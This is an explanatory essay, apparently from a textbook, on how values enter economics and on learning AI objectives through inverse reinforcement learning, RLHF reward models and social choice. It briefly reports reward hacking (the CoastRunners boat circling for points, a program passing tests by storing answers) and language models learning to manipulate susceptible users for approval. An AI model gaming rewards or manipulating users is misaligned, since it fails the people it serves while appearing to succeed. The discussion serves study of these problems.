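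Suppose 100 people earn £300 a week, and a new law raises the minimum to £330. If three of them lose their jobs, the other 97 gain £2,910 a week between them and the three lose £900. If twelve lose their jobs, the gains are £2,640 and the losses £3,600. Someone who expects three job losses and someone who expects twelve may well disagree about the law for the reason Friedman gave, that they predict different effects. But two people who both expect three may also disagree, because one adds up the wages and the other thinks it wrong to put anyone out of work so that others can earn £30 a week more.

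In 1998 Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba published surveys of specialists at 40 leading American universities. They asked about policies, about values such as the importance of equality, and about facts, such as how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The economists' positions on policy were more closely related to their values than to their factual estimates. This is the most direct test of Friedman's claim that people disagree about policy mainly because they predict different effects, and it counts against the claim. However, Friedman was writing about citizens, not specialists, and the surveys covered only some of the relevant facts.

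Economists' values may also influence their estimates. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) reviews several studies of this. In one, Zubin Jelveh and colleagues inferred American economists' politics from their campaign donations, the petitions they signed and the phrases in their articles. These politics were correlated with the size of the effects the economists reported on policy-relevant questions. Their politics may have influenced their results, or they may have adopted their politics because of what they found.

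Others have found less division. In 2013 Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl studied how 51 economists from seven leading departments answered policy questions, and found much agreement and no split between liberals and conservatives. Three years later, Tod van Gunten and colleagues analysed the same answers with a different model. They also found agreement on many issues, but reported that the remaining disagreements followed a consistent ideological pattern.

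Even a purely factual dispute can be hard to settle if researchers feel loyal to one answer. Robbins wrote that a wage above the market level "necessarily involves unemployment", and he presented this as an elementary deduction. In the 1990s, David Card and Alan Krueger reported that some increases in the minimum wage had caused little or no job loss. Card later stopped studying the subject, partly because the work had lost him friends. In an interview that Javdani and Chang quote, he said that some of them thought he had betrayed "the cause of economics as a whole".

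### Ideals hidden in concepts

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1954) argued in *The Political Element in the Development of Economic Theory*, first published in Swedish in 1930, that political ideology had entered economic theory itself through the ideas of value, freedom and collective housekeeping. Economists rarely stated a moral principle openly. Instead, as Myrdal (1990) explained in *The Role of Economics in Politics*, a reprinted chapter of the book, they introduced it as a general concept. For example, he traced the classical theory of value to the doctrine that labour is the natural basis of property.

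Collective housekeeping is the picture of a nation as a family managing one budget. Suppose a trade agreement raises incomes in the cities by £30 million and lowers them in a fishing region by £20 million. Saying that the country is £10 million better off counts every pound equally, as an unweighted cost-benefit analysis does. That might be simple arithmetic for a family that shares its money, but the fishermen receive none of the gain. Picturing the nation as a household makes it easy to miss that counting every pound equally is a choice.

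A concept's political origin doesn't prove that it is still political. Economists took the word "utility" from Bentham, but Hicks and Allen's theory of demand predicts the same purchases whether or not pleasure is good. Myrdal's argument is stronger when an economist still relies on the old meaning, for example by defining utility as a ranking but then calling a policy beneficial because it raises utility.

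Myrdal first hoped to remove such ideals from economics. He later concluded that all social research depends on values, and that researchers should state theirs openly. Caldas and Neves point out that he still described social science as a search for objective truth. The two positions are compatible, because a reader who rejects a stated value can see which conclusions to drop. But economists can state their values only if they know what they are assuming, and Myrdal's own history suggests that they are often unaware of it.

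### Words that describe and evaluate

In the early 2000s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the economist Vivian Walsh argued that many words describe and evaluate at once, in a way that can't be separated. Putnam's main example was "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel both describes and criticises him. We can't replace the word with a neutral phrase such as "causes great suffering", because surgeons before anaesthetics caused great suffering and most of them weren't cruel. We have to understand what is wrong with cruelty to apply the word correctly to new cases. Putnam and Walsh thought that economists depend on such words, including "welfare" and "efficient".

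Suppose every income doubles while prices stay the same. If a statistician counts people as poor when their income is below 60 per cent of the median, exactly as many people are poor as before. If she instead counts those who can't afford a fixed list of necessities, far fewer are poor. She can publish both figures, but if a newspaper asks her whether poverty has fallen, she has to decide whether being poor means lacking necessities or lacking what one needs to live as one's neighbours do.

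Economists seem better able to separate description from praise in the word "efficient". They call a situation Pareto efficient if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If Ann owns all the bread in a village and wants to keep every loaf, it is efficient for her to keep it while Bob starves. An economist who worried that the word sounded like praise could call the situation "type P" instead, and all her theorems would still hold.

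The definition still contains "better off", which is also evaluative. She could replace it with "higher in the person's own ranking", but then a minister may ask why he should care whether a situation is type P. A follower of Robbins would say that the minister has to supply that reason himself. So the entanglement of fact and value doesn't show that neutral economics is impossible, only that economists aren't practising it when they call a policy efficient and expect people to take this as a recommendation.

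An economist who avoided evaluative words altogether would lose some of her ability to describe people's lives. Mongin notes that "poor", for example, has factual implications as well as an evaluative meaning, since it helps us predict what choices a person will make.

### Taking tastes as given

Suppose a country's only television company has shown almost nothing but football for thirty years, and most viewers now want more of it. An economist who takes tastes as given can predict, without taking any view of the company, that a drama channel would fail. But if she also advises the government that the present programmes serve viewers best, she faces the same difficulty as the council deciding whether to close its town centre to cars.

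Critics conclude that taking preferences as given favours whatever institutions formed them. This is a good objection to economists who measure welfare by present preferences and say they have added no values of their own, since choosing present preferences over later ones is itself a value judgement. Robbins avoids it because he denied that economics gives us any reason to presume that the valuations of the market-place "are ethically respectable".

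Liberals reply that if economists stop taking tastes as given, somebody has to decide which tastes are better, probably an official who will favor his own. Robbins observed that in a planned economy without market prices, the planner's valuations determine what it produces, as the head of an old family estate decides for everyone on it. The officials who banned *Lady Chatterley's Lover* presumably thought they were protecting its readers. If economists refuse to rank tastes, such officials at least can't claim that economics supports them.

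This is a strong reason for restraint, but a moral one, because it depends on valuing people's freedom to follow their own tastes above any improvement an official might make. Robbins recognised this when he wrote that anyone who values individual liberty has good reason to favour the results of free exchange, but that economics can't show that liberty should come before other ends.

Refusing to judge tastes also protects viewers only from officials, not from the television company's influence. The government could license a second channel for drama without saying that drama is better than football, and viewers could then find out whether they like drama. Liberals and their critics can both support that. They are more likely to disagree about whether taxpayers should subsidise the channel if few people watch it at first.

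### An experiment on economists

Robbins's separation also requires economists to keep their own values out of their assessments of evidence and argument. If they judged a statement only by its content, it wouldn't matter whose name was on it. Javdani and Chang tested this between October 2017 and April 2018. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries, about 92 per cent of them academics with doctorates, to rate 15 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Everyone read the same statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists, but the researchers randomly varied the names attached to them. One statement, for instance, was attributed to either the economist Friedrich Hayek or Sigmund Freud. A separate group saw no names.

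Economists' agreement with a statement averaged about 3.6 when it was attributed to a mainstream name. With a less mainstream name, agreement was 0.26 points lower, or 22 per cent of a standard deviation, as if about one economist in four had moved one step down the scale. It fell significantly for 12 of the 15 statements. With no name, agreement was 0.41 points lower than with a mainstream name, and it fell for all 15. Yet 82 per cent of the participants said that people should reject an argument only because of its content.

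Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, objected that deferring to authority may be rational. A busy reader who knows that an author has usually been right has some reason to trust the author's next claim. Javdani and Chang replied that if mainstream authors were simply more reliable, changing the name should affect economists of all political views about equally. But the change lowered agreement by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation among those on the far left and 36 per cent among those on the far right.

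This is good evidence that politics affects whom economists trust. It doesn't quite show that they are biased, because people who have read different things can sincerely disagree about which authors are reliable. Javdani and Chang point out that there is no objective measure of the authors' credibility, but without one, nobody can show that the participants gave the names too much weight.

Ideology also can't be the whole explanation. Economists agreed more with statements attributed to a less mainstream author than with statements attributed to no one, so they seem to be impressed by a well-known author even when he is an outsider. But the researchers told the group that saw no names that the sources had been left out so that people would judge the content, which may have made that group more critical.

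The sample has weaknesses too. Very roughly 15 per cent of the economists invited took part, and 863 of the 3,288 participants dropped out before the end. Those who care most about ideology in economics may have been the most likely to finish. The researchers also chose complex statements that leave room for interpretation, so economists may rely less on the name attached to a claim when they check a calculation in their own field.

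In *Manufacturing ‘Economics’ Minds*, Javdani and Chang (2025) report a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries, and again found that names influenced the students' judgements. According to IZA, the research institute that published the paper, doctoral students showed the most bias, although they claimed to judge independently. Doctoral training may have taught them whom to trust, or students who already trusted mainstream authors may have been more likely to stay for a doctorate.

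Researchers face the same difficulty in deciding whether economics makes people selfish. *A Short History of Economics As a Moral Science* (Alvey, 1999) describes an experiment in which first-year graduate students of economics contributed much less to a group than other people did. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan concluded that training in economics was partly responsible for such differences. But ten years later, Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied donations by students at the University of Zurich to two charitable funds. Students of business economics gave less than others from the start, and the gap didn't widen as they studied further. If that is typical, economists may have unusual values that don't come from their training.

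## Learning an artificial agent's objective from human choices

Economists can let people choose their own ends, but an engineer who builds an artificial agent has to give it an objective. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The engineer decides what earns reward and can easily choose badly. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The system drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and never completed the course.

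Researchers try to learn an artificial agent's reward function from people, either by watching what they do or by asking them to choose between samples of the agent's output. Both methods rely on theories of choice that economists developed to explain how people shop and gamble.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell turned into a set of algorithms in 2000, is a way to find a reward that observed behaviour would maximise. Suppose engineers want a car to drive as a good taxi driver does. They list the situations she can be in, the actions she can take and the likely results of each action. They record her driving and search for a reward function under which her way of driving is the best available. Then they train the car to maximise that reward, perhaps in streets where she has never driven.

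Each step relies on an economic assumption. When the engineers list the likely results, they assume that the driver's beliefs match their own. If she avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, they will infer that she dislikes the bridge. They use revealed preference when they treat the record as evidence of what she wants. In searching for a reward, they assume that she maximises expected utility, and in the last step they assume that more of what she was maximising is a good result.

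Many rewards fit the same observed behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers mostly allow for mistakes instead, by assuming that people choose an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If one route is worth 2 to a driver and another is worth 1, she takes the better one e²/(e² + e) of the time, or about 73 per cent.

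Models that treat people's mistakes as random don't account for regular ones. Suppose a man wants to give up smoking but buys a packet every evening. If his purchases were random mistakes, he would skip some evenings, so engineers using such a model will conclude that he values cigarettes highly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that some researchers have built versions that allow for particular weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to the present. But these researchers have to decide in advance which weaknesses to look for.

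### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine could not learn both what a person wants and how well she pursues it just by watching her. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her reward into behaviour and includes her biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we now give the opposite planner the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

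(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An anti-rational agent always does whatever serves its goal worst, so it acts exactly like a rational agent with the opposite goal. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella whenever it rains could be a rational agent who wants to stay dry or an anti-rational agent who wants to get wet.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does | How a machine should help her |
|---|---|---|---|
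| To stay dry | Picks the best action for her goal | Takes the umbrella | Keep her dry |
| To get wet | Picks the worst action for her goal | Takes the umbrella | Soak her |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Takes the umbrella | No help needed |

Watching a person for longer would not settle what she prefers, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. The problem is worse than the familiar one that utility has no natural zero or unit, because reversing the sign of every reward reverses her ranking of outcomes, whereas changing the zero or unit does not.

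Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine that chose the simplest explanation would tend to choose a wrong one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The anti-rational explanation is only slightly longer than the rational one, because it just adds two minus signs. Another very short explanation gives the woman a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which implies that she never makes a mistake. The account we would give of a real person is longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which that account is the shortest, so this part of their argument is not a strict proof.

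We can tell from the woman's umbrella that she wants to stay dry only because we assume that other people are roughly like us. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's principle about "is" and "ought", and conclude that engineers have to supply normative assumptions that no observation can provide. An engineer could rule out the anti-rational explanation by assuming that people are mostly competent. That assumption settles the case of the umbrella but not that of the smoker, because we are unsure whether he is achieving his goal or failing at it.

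### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs instead of demonstrating what to do. Developers start with a language model that can predict text and train it on examples of good answers. The model then writes two responses to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

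| Step | What developers do | Economic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Ask a rater to pick one of two responses | The choice reveals what the rater prefers |
| Scoring | Give each response a number that explains the choices | Choices follow a single utility scale, apart from random errors |
| Pooling | Fit one reward model to all the raters | Disagreements between raters are errors too |
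| Optimising | Train the system to earn high scores | A higher expected score is a better result |

The usual formula for the scoring step is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater chooses one option over another depends only on the gap between their rewards, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if it is 2. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies this formula for choice probabilities as the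 binary logit model that economists use to study choices between two options.

The formula requires more than transitivity. If raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, and B over C 60 per cent of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over C 69 per cent of the time, which may not be true of real raters.

Developers also have to guess what raters care about. Rawat simulated a worker who can say which of two careers she prefers, and who cares about both pay and the other attractions of a job. A model that assumed she cared about both, and had to learn only how much weight she gave each, found a policy worth 99.9 per cent of the best possible after 25 comparisons. A flexible neural network needed 5,000 comparisons to do as well. A model that treated all jobs as equally attractive apart from pay levelled off at about 91 per cent, however many comparisons it had, because it left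 out something she wanted.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model's responses drift too far from its earlier ones. Without it, the model can find odd responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The size of the penalty also determines how strongly a small difference in reward affects the result. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the ideal outcome of training multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by

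exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

### A 60/40 split

Suppose 100 raters each compare A and B once, and 60 choose A. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether each rater would choose A 60 per cent of the time, or 60 of them would always choose A and the other 40 would always choose B.

If the language model originally wrote A and B equally often, it now writes A 60 per cent of the time when λ is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1. The higher rate might be reasonable if everyone wavers and A is probably a little better. But if the raters belong to two groups who firmly disagree, the 40 per cent of people who prefer B almost never get it.

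Developers could distinguish the two cases by asking each rater twice. Waverers would repeat their answer only 52 per cent of the time, while members of the firm groups would always repeat theirs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematical results of this kind. With one comparison per person, nobody can tell an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but two per person can be enough under fairly mild conditions.

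A pooled reward model can't distinguish evenly split raters from indifferent ones, because neither group produces a reward gap. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such a model can't distinguish an even split from full agreement. Taken literally, that is wrong, because unanimous raters produce a large reward gap.

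A pooled reward can also be higher for the response that does less good in total. Suppose A is worth 1 unit more than B to 75 people, while B is worth 6 units more than A to the other 25. If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. A therefore wins 55 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though A would give the first group only 75 extra units while B would give the second group 150. The strong preferences count for too little because a person who already picks B 99.8 per cent of the time can hardly pick it more often.

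This calculation assumes that one person's unit equals another's. A unit is the difference in value between two options at which someone picks the one she prefers 73 per cent of the time, so a decisive person counts as having stronger preferences than a hesitant one. Edgeworth's unit, the smallest noticeable pleasure, had the same weakness, since it gave more weight to people who could draw finer distinctions.

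### What pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly an alignment method can serve users whose preferences differ. They describe standard RLHF as fitting the utility of a "mythical" user to the choices of many different real ones. They define a method's distortion as the best average utility that any system could give users, divided by the average utility that the method gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

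The model assigns each response a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and a number β measures how reliably users pick what they like more. At a β of 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. That is about 2.5 here, so even the best method can't guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the achievable average. Nash learning, a rival to RLHF, has the lowest distortion possible. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. For large β, standard RLHF has at least about twice that distortion, even with no limit on how far it can drift from the original model. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare.

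These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that ordinary users lose this much. But their result shows that pooling is not guaranteed to satisfy people even on average.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the Bradley–Terry method ranks responses from pooled choices in the same order as the Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. It tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which may be why its critics expect bland results.

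The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. As in the example of voters who ranked X, Y and Z, adding a third option can change which of the other two wins. If Z is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y, adding it can make Y beat X even though most raters prefer X to Y. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the winner may depend on how many versions of each answer the sample contains.

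Arrow's theorem implies that no way of combining rankings is perfect, but a reward model can make a mistake that ordinary voting rules avoid. It can rank B above A even if every rater prefers A. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In practice, a reward model scores features of a response and must apply the same weights to every response, so the weights that best explain the other comparisons may get this one wrong. Rawat reproduced the failure in all 30 runs of a simulation with plenty of data. Because the example was built to produce the failure, the simulation shows that more data does not prevent it but does not show that it is common.

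In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 human raters from their choices between language-model responses. They first proved that pooled RLHF has the same effect on each person's expected welfare as answering every question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the system faces the same questions in use as in training, and that it keeps the proportions in the data. It would therefore not apply to developers who turn a 60 per cent preference in the data into 98 per cent of the system's responses.

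In Wojtowicz and colleagues' data, both pooled RLHF and a system designed to maximise total welfare left some raters worse off than choosing between the two responses by coin toss. The harm therefore comes partly from disagreement among raters, and a better estimate of the average preference would not remove it. They could prevent it by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, but average welfare fell as they raised the minimum. Following a random rater lost only a limited share of total welfare on this and three other datasets, so the theoretical worst cases may be rare in practice. These findings depend on estimates of each rater's preferences that used only 15 features of the responses.

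### Systems that change what people want

A system that people use every day may change the raters' preferences, which this section has so far treated as fixed while developers learn them. A council's traffic policy can similarly change what residents want from their town.

Suppose a viewer gets 6 units of enjoyment a day from documentaries and 5 from angry political videos, but after 30 days of angry videos she would get 9 units a day from them. Over 90 days, documentaries would give her 540 units. The angry videos would give her 690, with 150 from the first 30 days and 540 from the remaining 60. A system that picks the best video for each day shows documentaries. A system that plans ahead to maximise her total enjoyment over the 90 days shows the angry videos and changes her tastes, although she prefers documentaries at the start. By her original tastes, 90 days of angry videos are worth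 only 450 units.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces formal models of this problem to 2022 work on recommender systems and a 2024 extension to reinforcement learning in general. It also describes the opposite danger, that a system that holds people to their past preferences becomes less and less suitable as they and their society change. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem by fixing the reward when they collect the data.

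There is some experimental evidence that training on feedback can teach a system to influence the people who give it. In work presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2 per cent of users, and behaved normally with the others. But real people may respond differently, and a system can win someone's approval without changing her lasting preferences.

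*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. Developers would measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and those under some baseline, then set one limit for each step and another for the total. Suppose a viewer would pick a documentary 60 per cent of the time under the baseline but only 30 per cent of the time after a month with the system. The difference is 30 percentage points, so a limit of 10 would rule the system out.

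The limit would be useful against rapid manipulation, but someone has to choose the baseline. If the viewer would otherwise have used a rival app that made her even angrier, the first system might look harmless by comparison. Distance from the baseline also doesn't distinguish a new taste for opera from a new gambling habit. *Constructive Alignment* treats change as natural and focuses mainly on shifts that leave people worse off. To identify those shifts, developers need a view of welfare that isn't based solely on what the person now prefers.

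### What alignment researchers mean by values

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend or as human values require. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined what 94 alignment papers took values to be. It found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation. It also found that 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant. One exception, the 2022 paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described its target as the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

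Smart and colleagues' selection method probably raised some of these figures. They started from four highly cited papers about training systems on human preferences and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They then ranked these by citations and kept those that seriously discussed value alignment. Researchers who cite papers on RLHF are likely to use preferences, and RLHF maximises a reward by design, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. The figures therefore describe an influential part of the field before 2025, not everyone who works on alignment now.

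The annotators also disagreed about several questions. Two people read each paper. The table shows their agreement and their kappa, a statistic that is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Question about each paper | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat values as preferences or as principles? | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 84% | 0.37 |
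| Does it define value? | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it recognise one kind of value or several? | 54% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as fixed or changing? | 51% | 0.13 |

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the papers fall into one category, so the figures on preferences and utility maximisation are probably sound. The finding that 79 per cent did not define values is less certain, and the finding that 53 per cent treated values as fixed is too unreliable to support much.

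Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who adopts this framework must believe that values are individual, unchanging and measurable on one scale. That seems too strong. An economist can use Afriat's theorem without thinking that a preference is only a pattern of purchases, and an engineer can use a reward model as a rough tool. But whatever the engineer believes, the model will still treat a split between two groups as a small difference in quality.

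### Written principles and checkable tasks

Developers now supplement human ratings with written principles. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to a short list of principles. The model then compares pairs of responses using the same principles, and developers fit a preference model to these comparisons. In late 2024 OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

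Principles let developers state a value directly instead of hoping that raters' choices reflect it. But when a model uses the principles to compare responses, developers often still use the same mathematics. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains its reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, and describes preference data in general as often based on language models' judgements. Rawat points out that such preferences no longer come from a sample of people. They depend on who wrote the principles and how the judging model was trained, so an economist could not treat them as anybody's revealed preferences.

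For some tasks, developers do not need a reward model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, it rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for writing programs that passed a set of tests. No rater had to compare answers, so the problem of the 60/40 split did not arise. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, where nobody can write a simple test for a good answer.

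A checkable reward still has to represent what somebody wants. A user who asks for a program to calculate tax wants the right figure for every taxpayer. If the developers test it on 20 taxpayers, a program that stores those 20 answers and returns arbitrary figures for everyone else earns the full reward.

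## Targets for artificial agents other than preferences

A tax program that returns arbitrary figures fails its user by not giving him what he wanted, but an assistant may also fail a user by giving him exactly what he asks for. Suppose Greg asks his AI assistant to find a betting site that will take £200 tonight. He has gambled on most nights this year. In January he told the assistant to help him keep to £50 a month, and he has already lost that much this month. The £200 is part of the rent that he and his partner Hana owe on Friday, and Hana doesn't know.

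If the assistant should satisfy the preference Greg is expressing, it should find the site and needs to know only which sites will accept his card. His past choices support the same conclusion, since he bets nearly every night. A defender of preferences could instead count what Greg wanted in January, or what he would want if he were calm and well informed. But, as with other laundered preferences, somebody has to decide which of his preferences has authority.

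### The four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call an approach to alignment preferentist if it treats preferences as basic. They identify four theses, and say that most approaches assume at least two of them:

- People's behaviour is well described as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
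- A system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- A system aligned with several people does the same for their combined preferences.

Their main objection is that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. A preference is therefore evidence, sometimes bad evidence, of what someone values. If Greg's preferences change because he learns something, a system can aim at the better-informed ones. But an addictive environment can change what he wants without teaching him anything, and then the system can't use more information to decide which preferences to serve.

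Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward functions for narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries usually knows how much quality she would give up for a lower price, and a system can maximise a score that reflects that trade-off. They see more danger in an assistant that maximises its total reward across everything a person does. If it earns 9 points for booking a holiday and 4 for helping with a family quarrel, it can raise its total by steering the user towards holidays.

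### Standards for a role

Some researchers propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role instead of preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. These researchers think developers already do something like this with RLHF, because raters often judge how well a response follows instructions rather than how much they personally like it. For example, a rater who dislikes poetry can still tell which of two poems is a proper sonnet.

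On their account, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, and doesn't claim to know the best option in a hard choice. It respects other people, and may put a user's values ahead of his immediate request. It would presumably remind Greg of his limit and the rent, and might decline to find the site. But it should also respect his autonomy, and Greg may say that he has changed his mind since January. A hotel concierge and a debt counsellor can both assist people well and still answer Greg differently, and an assistant supplied by a casino may have the role of taking his bet.

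For this reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. They argue that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's gains and losses. That seems right. Greg, Hana and a neighbour called Ivan, who can easily afford the £20 a month he bets, might all accept "don't help a man break his own spending limit tonight" while disagreeing about how bad gambling is.

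A negotiated rule can also protect a minority. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers favours allowing it, but the copyright holders could reasonably reject a rule that allows it, and they might be given a veto.

When people can't agree, or nobody has consulted them, a system could follow the norms they would hypothetically accept. This avoids much negotiation, but someone still has to work out what each person would accept.

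### Reasons behind a ranking

A preference ranking that puts betting first doesn't show whether the person enjoys betting, feels compelled to bet, or hopes to win back lost rent money. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which represent people's reasons and shared norms as well as their choices. Such a model limits what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without specifying what people should say.

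They also criticise written principles. If developers tell a system to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" doesn't settle whether the system should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

They describe four ways to add structure. Developers can restrict what a value may be about, for instance by excluding things people want only as a means. They can require a link to real practice, so that a norm counts only if a community accepts it. They can test whether a value holds up from many points of view. Or they can require a new value to improve on an old one, perhaps by accounting for something the old one overlooked.

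Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed for collecting values. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they pay attention to when deciding. Someone who first wanted to quote the Bible to her might, on reflection, care about her chance to consult mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Their judgements form a network called a moral graph, and an algorithm uses it to pick the values that participants consider wisest.

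In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but it doesn't show that an assistant built on it would behave well. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

If the interviewer asked Greg about his betting, he might mention winning back the rent, the thrill, and being someone Hana can rely on. The method would leave out winning back the rent because it is only a means. The thrill isn't a means to anything, so it could count as a value. Ranking reliability above the thrill requires people's judgements about which is wiser, and Greg may not share those judgements at eleven at night. The model describes his choice much more fully than a ranking does, but other people's judgements may end up deciding that choice.

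Edelman and colleagues also want to change the institutions around AI systems, because a company that earns money from compulsive use has little reason to deploy an assistant that discourages it. They suggest intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay suppliers according to how well those users' lives went by their own values. This would require a measure that suppliers couldn't manipulate, which remains an open problem.

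### Gaps in the instructions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a faulty reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. A barista's contract may require her to serve coffee but not cover what to do if a customer collapses. She calls an ambulance anyway, because law, custom and ordinary decency fill the gap, whereas a machine rewarded for each cup would go on making coffee.

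In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if an employer rewards a measured task too strongly, a worker may neglect the tasks that aren't measured. Suppose a barista can make 20 cups of coffee an hour, or make 15 and keep the machine clean. If she is paid by the cup, she has a reason to let the machine get dirty, so a fixed wage may work better.

A fixed wage works partly because the barista has motives of her own. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that human agents have values before anyone hires them, whereas developers have to program an artificial agent's objectives. The barista's values can bring her into conflict with her employer, but they also lead her to call the ambulance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on building AI that can replicate how people connect an incomplete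 contract with the norms around it.

Greg's instruction in January didn't say whether he could cancel it late at night. British rules make licensed betting sites wait 24 hours before they raise a customer's deposit limit at his request. An assistant could borrow that rule and make Greg wait a day before raising his limit. This is attractive because it gives him time to reconsider without overruling him for good. But outside norms can conflict, since a human secretary would normally follow her employer's latest instruction, and some countries may have no rule about betting limits to borrow.

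### Effects on other people

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. The system is not directly aligned if this dismays Mark, but if he doesn't care, it is directly aligned and socially misaligned.

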